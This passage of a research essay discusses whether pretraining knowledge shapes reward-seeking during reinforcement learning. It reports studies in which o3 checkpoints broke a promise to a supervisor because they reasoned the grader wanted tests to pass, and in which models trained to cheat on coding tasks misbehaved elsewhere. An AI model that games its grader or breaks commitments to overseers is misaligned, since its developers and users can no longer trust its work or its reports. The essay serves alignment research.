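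For such a model, more knowledge includes more knowledge of graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measured how strongly that knowledge steers behavior. They used the synthetic-document method that others had used to implant false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows which authority the model follows.

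They tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish the job only by using it. The last column gives their results in log-odds.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
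|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both checkpoints came from the same run, so a better pretrained base can't explain the difference between them. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, knowledge of what its developers wanted didn't stop the late checkpoint from breaking a promise. It recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, but it broke the promise after reasoning that the grader would want the tests to pass.

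The pattern also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, successive checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the models' preference changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more obedient to authority in general. The trend toward the grader was clear on some evaluations and weak or mixed on others.

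Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and measured list style, which is unrelated to cheating. The documents shifted an ordinary gpt-oss-120b toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. They shifted an ordinary Kimi K2.5 by 2 points and its cheating version by 15.

It isn't yet clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its training tasks and probably in how much reinforcement learning it received, and either difference could matter. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to produce reward-seeking, but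 we don't yet know how much training that takes.

### Why varied training may favor pleasing the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may create one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

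A simple count shows why this is plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 batches spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that is rewarded in only one environment is reinforced in 100 batches, while a strategy that is rewarded in every environment is reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the narrow habit is reinforced in only 10 batches, but the general strategy is still reinforced in all 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy, so it gains an advantage over narrow habits as environments are added, even if each environment could be solved by some honest method that doesn't consider the grader.

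Training would reinforce an honest general strategy, such as "work out what the user needs", in the same way wherever it earned as much reward as pleasing the grader. But when the reward is flawed, pleasing the grader earns more in every environment where the grader's verdict differs from the user's interest, however precisely the model knows that interest.

A low starting probability may not prevent this. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it loses is roughly a straight line when starting probability and task diversity are both on logarithmic scales. Multiplying the diversity by some constant factor can therefore offset each tenfold cut in the starting probability. Making reward-seeking rarer in the base model would delay it, but broadening the training could cancel that delay.

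Better pretraining may also make it easier for a model to try to satisfy its grader. OpenAI observes that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, including whether they are being evaluated. A model needs some of this awareness before it can try to satisfy a grader.

Reward errors can affect behavior beyond the tasks where they occur. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarize an Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered ways to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated settings. The Anthropic team had first told the models about such cheats, through synthetic documents or the prompt. In that case, the added knowledge allowed the flawed reward to cause the misbehavior.

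### Changing what the base model learns

Developers can choose what a base model is trained on, so they could try to build in protection before post-training begins. Researchers have selected pretraining data based on whether it contains dangerous facts, how good the text is, and how it describes the behavior of AI systems.

Filtering facts out of pretraining data can have a lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and held out far longer than models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. They could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt. This shows that gaps left by pretraining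 can be hard to fill, but it does not show that added knowledge is hard to override.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored passages for faults such as toxic language, marked them as good or bad, and pretrained small models on the marked text. When asked for good text, these models produced up to ten times less unwanted content than ordinary ones. Using the marked text from the start worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

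The experiment closest to a test of the protection hypothesis concerns behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents about AI systems behaving well cut the models' rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, and documents about them behaving badly raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. However, this was ordinary post-training that didn't reward the misaligned choice, so the result shows only that a disposition from pretraining can survive training that mostly doesn't target it.

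There is a theoretical reason to expect the starting point to matter when two behaviors earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasizes what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics in reinforcement learning. In the idealized model with a separate score for each behavior, suppose that honest work and pleasing the grader earn the same above-average reward, but honest work starts out twice as common. Training then samples honest work twice as often, so its score at first rises twice as fast and its lead grows. Pretraining could therefore determine which behavior becomes dominant. If pleasing the grader earns more, honest work has to stay ahead until training stops.

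None of these interventions isolates knowledge or tests it against a flawed reward. The experiments described earlier that varied pretraining data or compared pretraining checkpoints came close in design, but they rewarded correct answers. For a direct test, researchers could pretrain small models of equal size from scratch, varying only how often certain facts appear, and then train them all on a reward that favors a known falsehood about each fact. The reward would have to be the same for every model, because a better base model usually also makes a better reward model, and the two effects would otherwise be impossible to separate. The same runs could include a bonus for an irrelevant style and a few tasks whose grader is known to miss certain errors, to test whether knowledge that protects a fact also protects the rest of the model's behavior.
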